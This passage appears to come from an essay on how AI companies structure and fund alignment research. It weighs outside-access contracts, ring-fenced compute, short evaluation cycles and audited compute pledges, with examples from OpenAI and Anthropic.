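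An outside team could sign a contract for access to a company's models, but the company could refuse to renew it after an embarrassing result. A long contract with fixed terms would reduce this risk, but the company would have to promise access to models it hasn't built yet, whose dangers and commercial value it can't predict, so it would probably insist on a way out. Anthropic's alignment team has access without a contract, but it depends on its managers' goodwill, as Superalignment did.

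Ring-fencing makes it harder to respond to surprises. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and gave safety experiments priority, managers could act quickly because they controlled the chips. If most of the chips had belonged by contract to separate teams, managers would have had to negotiate first. A guaranteed minimum can also become a maximum if managers refuse every further request on the grounds that alignment already has its share.

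The main criticism of the research plan is also a reason to doubt short stages with clear tests. A team that has to pass a test every six months will prefer easily scored work, such as raising the PGR on a known task, to questions that nobody can score. An organisation could reserve part of its budget, perhaps a third, for research that outside judges assess only every two years, but that research would then have the distant deadline that short stages were meant to avoid.

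An organisation can follow Marblestone and Gamick's advice to keep goals flexible and still make a pledge that auditors check every quarter, because its research goals can change while its supply of compute stays fixed. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in 2023, when it set a date for a solution but left the supply of compute open.
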